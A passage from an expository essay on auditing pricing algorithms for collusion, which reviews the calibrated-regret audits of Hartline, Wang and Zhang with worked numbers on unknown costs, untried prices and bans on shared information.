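Regret depends on cost, because a high price makes more sense for a seller whose goods are expensive to supply. The auditor therefore calculates regret for every cost in a plausible range and uses the lowest result. For the seller in the example, the results are:

| Assumed cost | Estimated regret |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (true cost) | 0.064 |
| 1.1 | 0.045 |
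| 1.2 | 0.025 |
| 1.3 | 0.010 |

If the regulator accepts costs up to 1.3, a seller that charges the monopoly price 80% of the time will pass once the log is long enough. The coarse price grid makes passing easier. If prices between 1.66 and 1.925 were also available, the seller's cost would have to be about 1.53 for 1.925 to be the best reply to a rival charging the same price.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found the same problem with Q-learning sellers without memory. Two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 usually ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, seller 1 would fail the regulator's test if the regulator knew its true cost, but pass if the regulator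 considered a cost of 0.3 plausible.

The experiment compared the estimated regret with the threshold but left out the margin of error. With 19 prices, 1% exploration and a million rounds, the formula gives a margin of about 150 at 95% confidence, while every seller in that market earns less than 1 per round. Every seller would therefore have failed the formal test, which includes the margin. The experiment is good evidence that unknown costs matter, but not that the complete audit works on a million rounds of data.

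Hartline and colleagues suggest treating the audit as a per se rule and using a rule-of-reason inquiry to narrow the range of costs. Vendors could also log the cost each customer enters into the software. Logging would detect a program that finds high prices by itself, but not a seller who enters a false cost.

### Prices that the seller never charges

The 2024 audit requires every price to have some chance of selection, so it cannot assess a seller who always charges one price. The 2025 refinement drops this requirement and assumes the worst about untried prices. Demand cannot rise with price, so an untried price could sell at most as much as the next lower price that the seller uses. If the seller uses no lower price, the auditor assumes that everyone would buy. The seller's pessimistic regret is the highest regret that fits the data, and the seller passes only if it is low.

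Suppose that a seller and its rival in the three-price market both always charge 1.473. The seller sells to 47% of customers, earns 0.223 and could not do better. But the auditor has no evidence that fewer people would buy at 1.925. If 47% still did, the seller would earn 0.436, so its pessimistic regret is 0.213 and it fails the audit. The refinement helps a seller that avoids a few prices, such as one that charges 2.99 instead of 3.00. It doesn't help a seller with a single fixed price, because the auditor has no data from which to estimate demand at other prices. Most rule-based software is likely to have the same problem.

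If a seller kept no record of its probabilities, the auditor can estimate them from how often each price appears over a period. Hartline and colleagues prove that this works when the probabilities change slowly enough, as they do under multiplicative weights with a low learning rate. But even if no probability changes by more than one in a million per round, their guarantee allows the estimates to be wrong by about 0.04 over a million rounds with 15 prices. That error is too large for a price that the seller charges 1% of the time, because the audit divides by the probability.

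### Why external regret is not enough

An audit of external regret would be simpler, but sellers would pass it in the high-price coarse correlated equilibria where rivals' prices move together. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which one seller has private information. Buyers' values for each product are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the costs are again 0.1 and 0.2. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 recognises buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, charges them 0.30, and charges everyone else 0.66.

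Seller 1 earns 0.1780 per buyer. The best single price, about 0.52, would have earned 0.1773, so its external regret is slightly negative. Yet it would gain 0.019 by replacing only the price of 0.66 with 0.52. Calibrated regret includes this gain because it is calculated separately for each price. Seller 1's use of its information to charge the first group 0.30 adds no calibrated regret, since that price is the best reply.

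The problem can arise without private information. The 2025 paper constructs such a market, in which one seller manipulates a mean-based learner into charging high prices for a fixed share of all rounds. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, and both have vanishing external regret.

Low calibrated regret at one firm does not mean the market is competitive. A no-swap-regret seller may still charge a high price because that is its best reply to an optimiser that keeps its own prices high. The seller would pass an audit that the optimiser would fail, so the regulator has to audit every firm in such a market.

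### What a failed audit would mean

A seller fails if its log does not show that the seller was close to its best reply at any plausible cost. Punishment strategies can cause a failure, but so can a poor learning rule, spontaneous coupling or too few experiments. Hartline and colleagues accept that sellers can fail for these other reasons, because good algorithms are available and a firm has little reason to use a bad one. A court would need other evidence to establish intent.

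A pass likewise applies only to one period of trading, not to the program in general. A seller who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive program will pass if the competitive one runs. The paper proves that no test based only on observed data could avoid this.

The hardest objection is that a sensible firm may have regret because it thinks ahead. Judge Breyer asked in a 1988 case how anyone could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. Hartline and colleagues regard even no-policy-regret algorithms, which take those reactions into account, as problematic for pricing, because they can reach outcomes where firms are not giving their best reply in each round. That position is defensible when future profit depends on rivals' reactions, but less convincing when it comes from customers or capacity. A landlord who leaves a flat empty now to let it for more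 next month has regret in this month's profit, and so does a shop that sells cheaply to attract regular customers. A regulator could include those later profits, but it would then need a model of future demand, and the audit would lose the advantage of relying on few assumptions.

### Would a ban on shared information be simpler?

Some lawmakers want to restrict communication between algorithms rather than measure regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite a US Senate bill and laws that California and New York enacted in 2025. They argue that banning all implicit exchange of information would also rule out learning that leads to competitive outcomes.

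Their proof starts from a learner that chooses among three actions while conditions change halfway through:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Second half | −1 | 1 | 0 |

No single action earns more than 0 over the whole period. A no-swap-regret learner must play action 1 for almost all of the first half, because it cannot predict that conditions will change. In the second half it can keep playing action 1 for at most a quarter of all rounds, since otherwise it would have done better to replace action 1 with action 3 throughout, and it must then switch to action 2. In total it earns at least 0.25 per round. Its own choices now help indicate the conditions it faces. The main theorem shows that the same can happen when the changing conditions come from another learner, such as one that uses multiplicative weights.

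The theorem proves that suitable games exist, but it does not show that ordinary pricing games are among them. In the standard logit duopoly, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, where a seller gains nothing from the information in its own prices, so a ban on such information would not stop sellers from reaching competitive prices. The theorem also concerns information that arises from play, not rent data that landlords give to a common vendor. Hartline and colleagues recommend closer scrutiny of shared vendors and of data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information.
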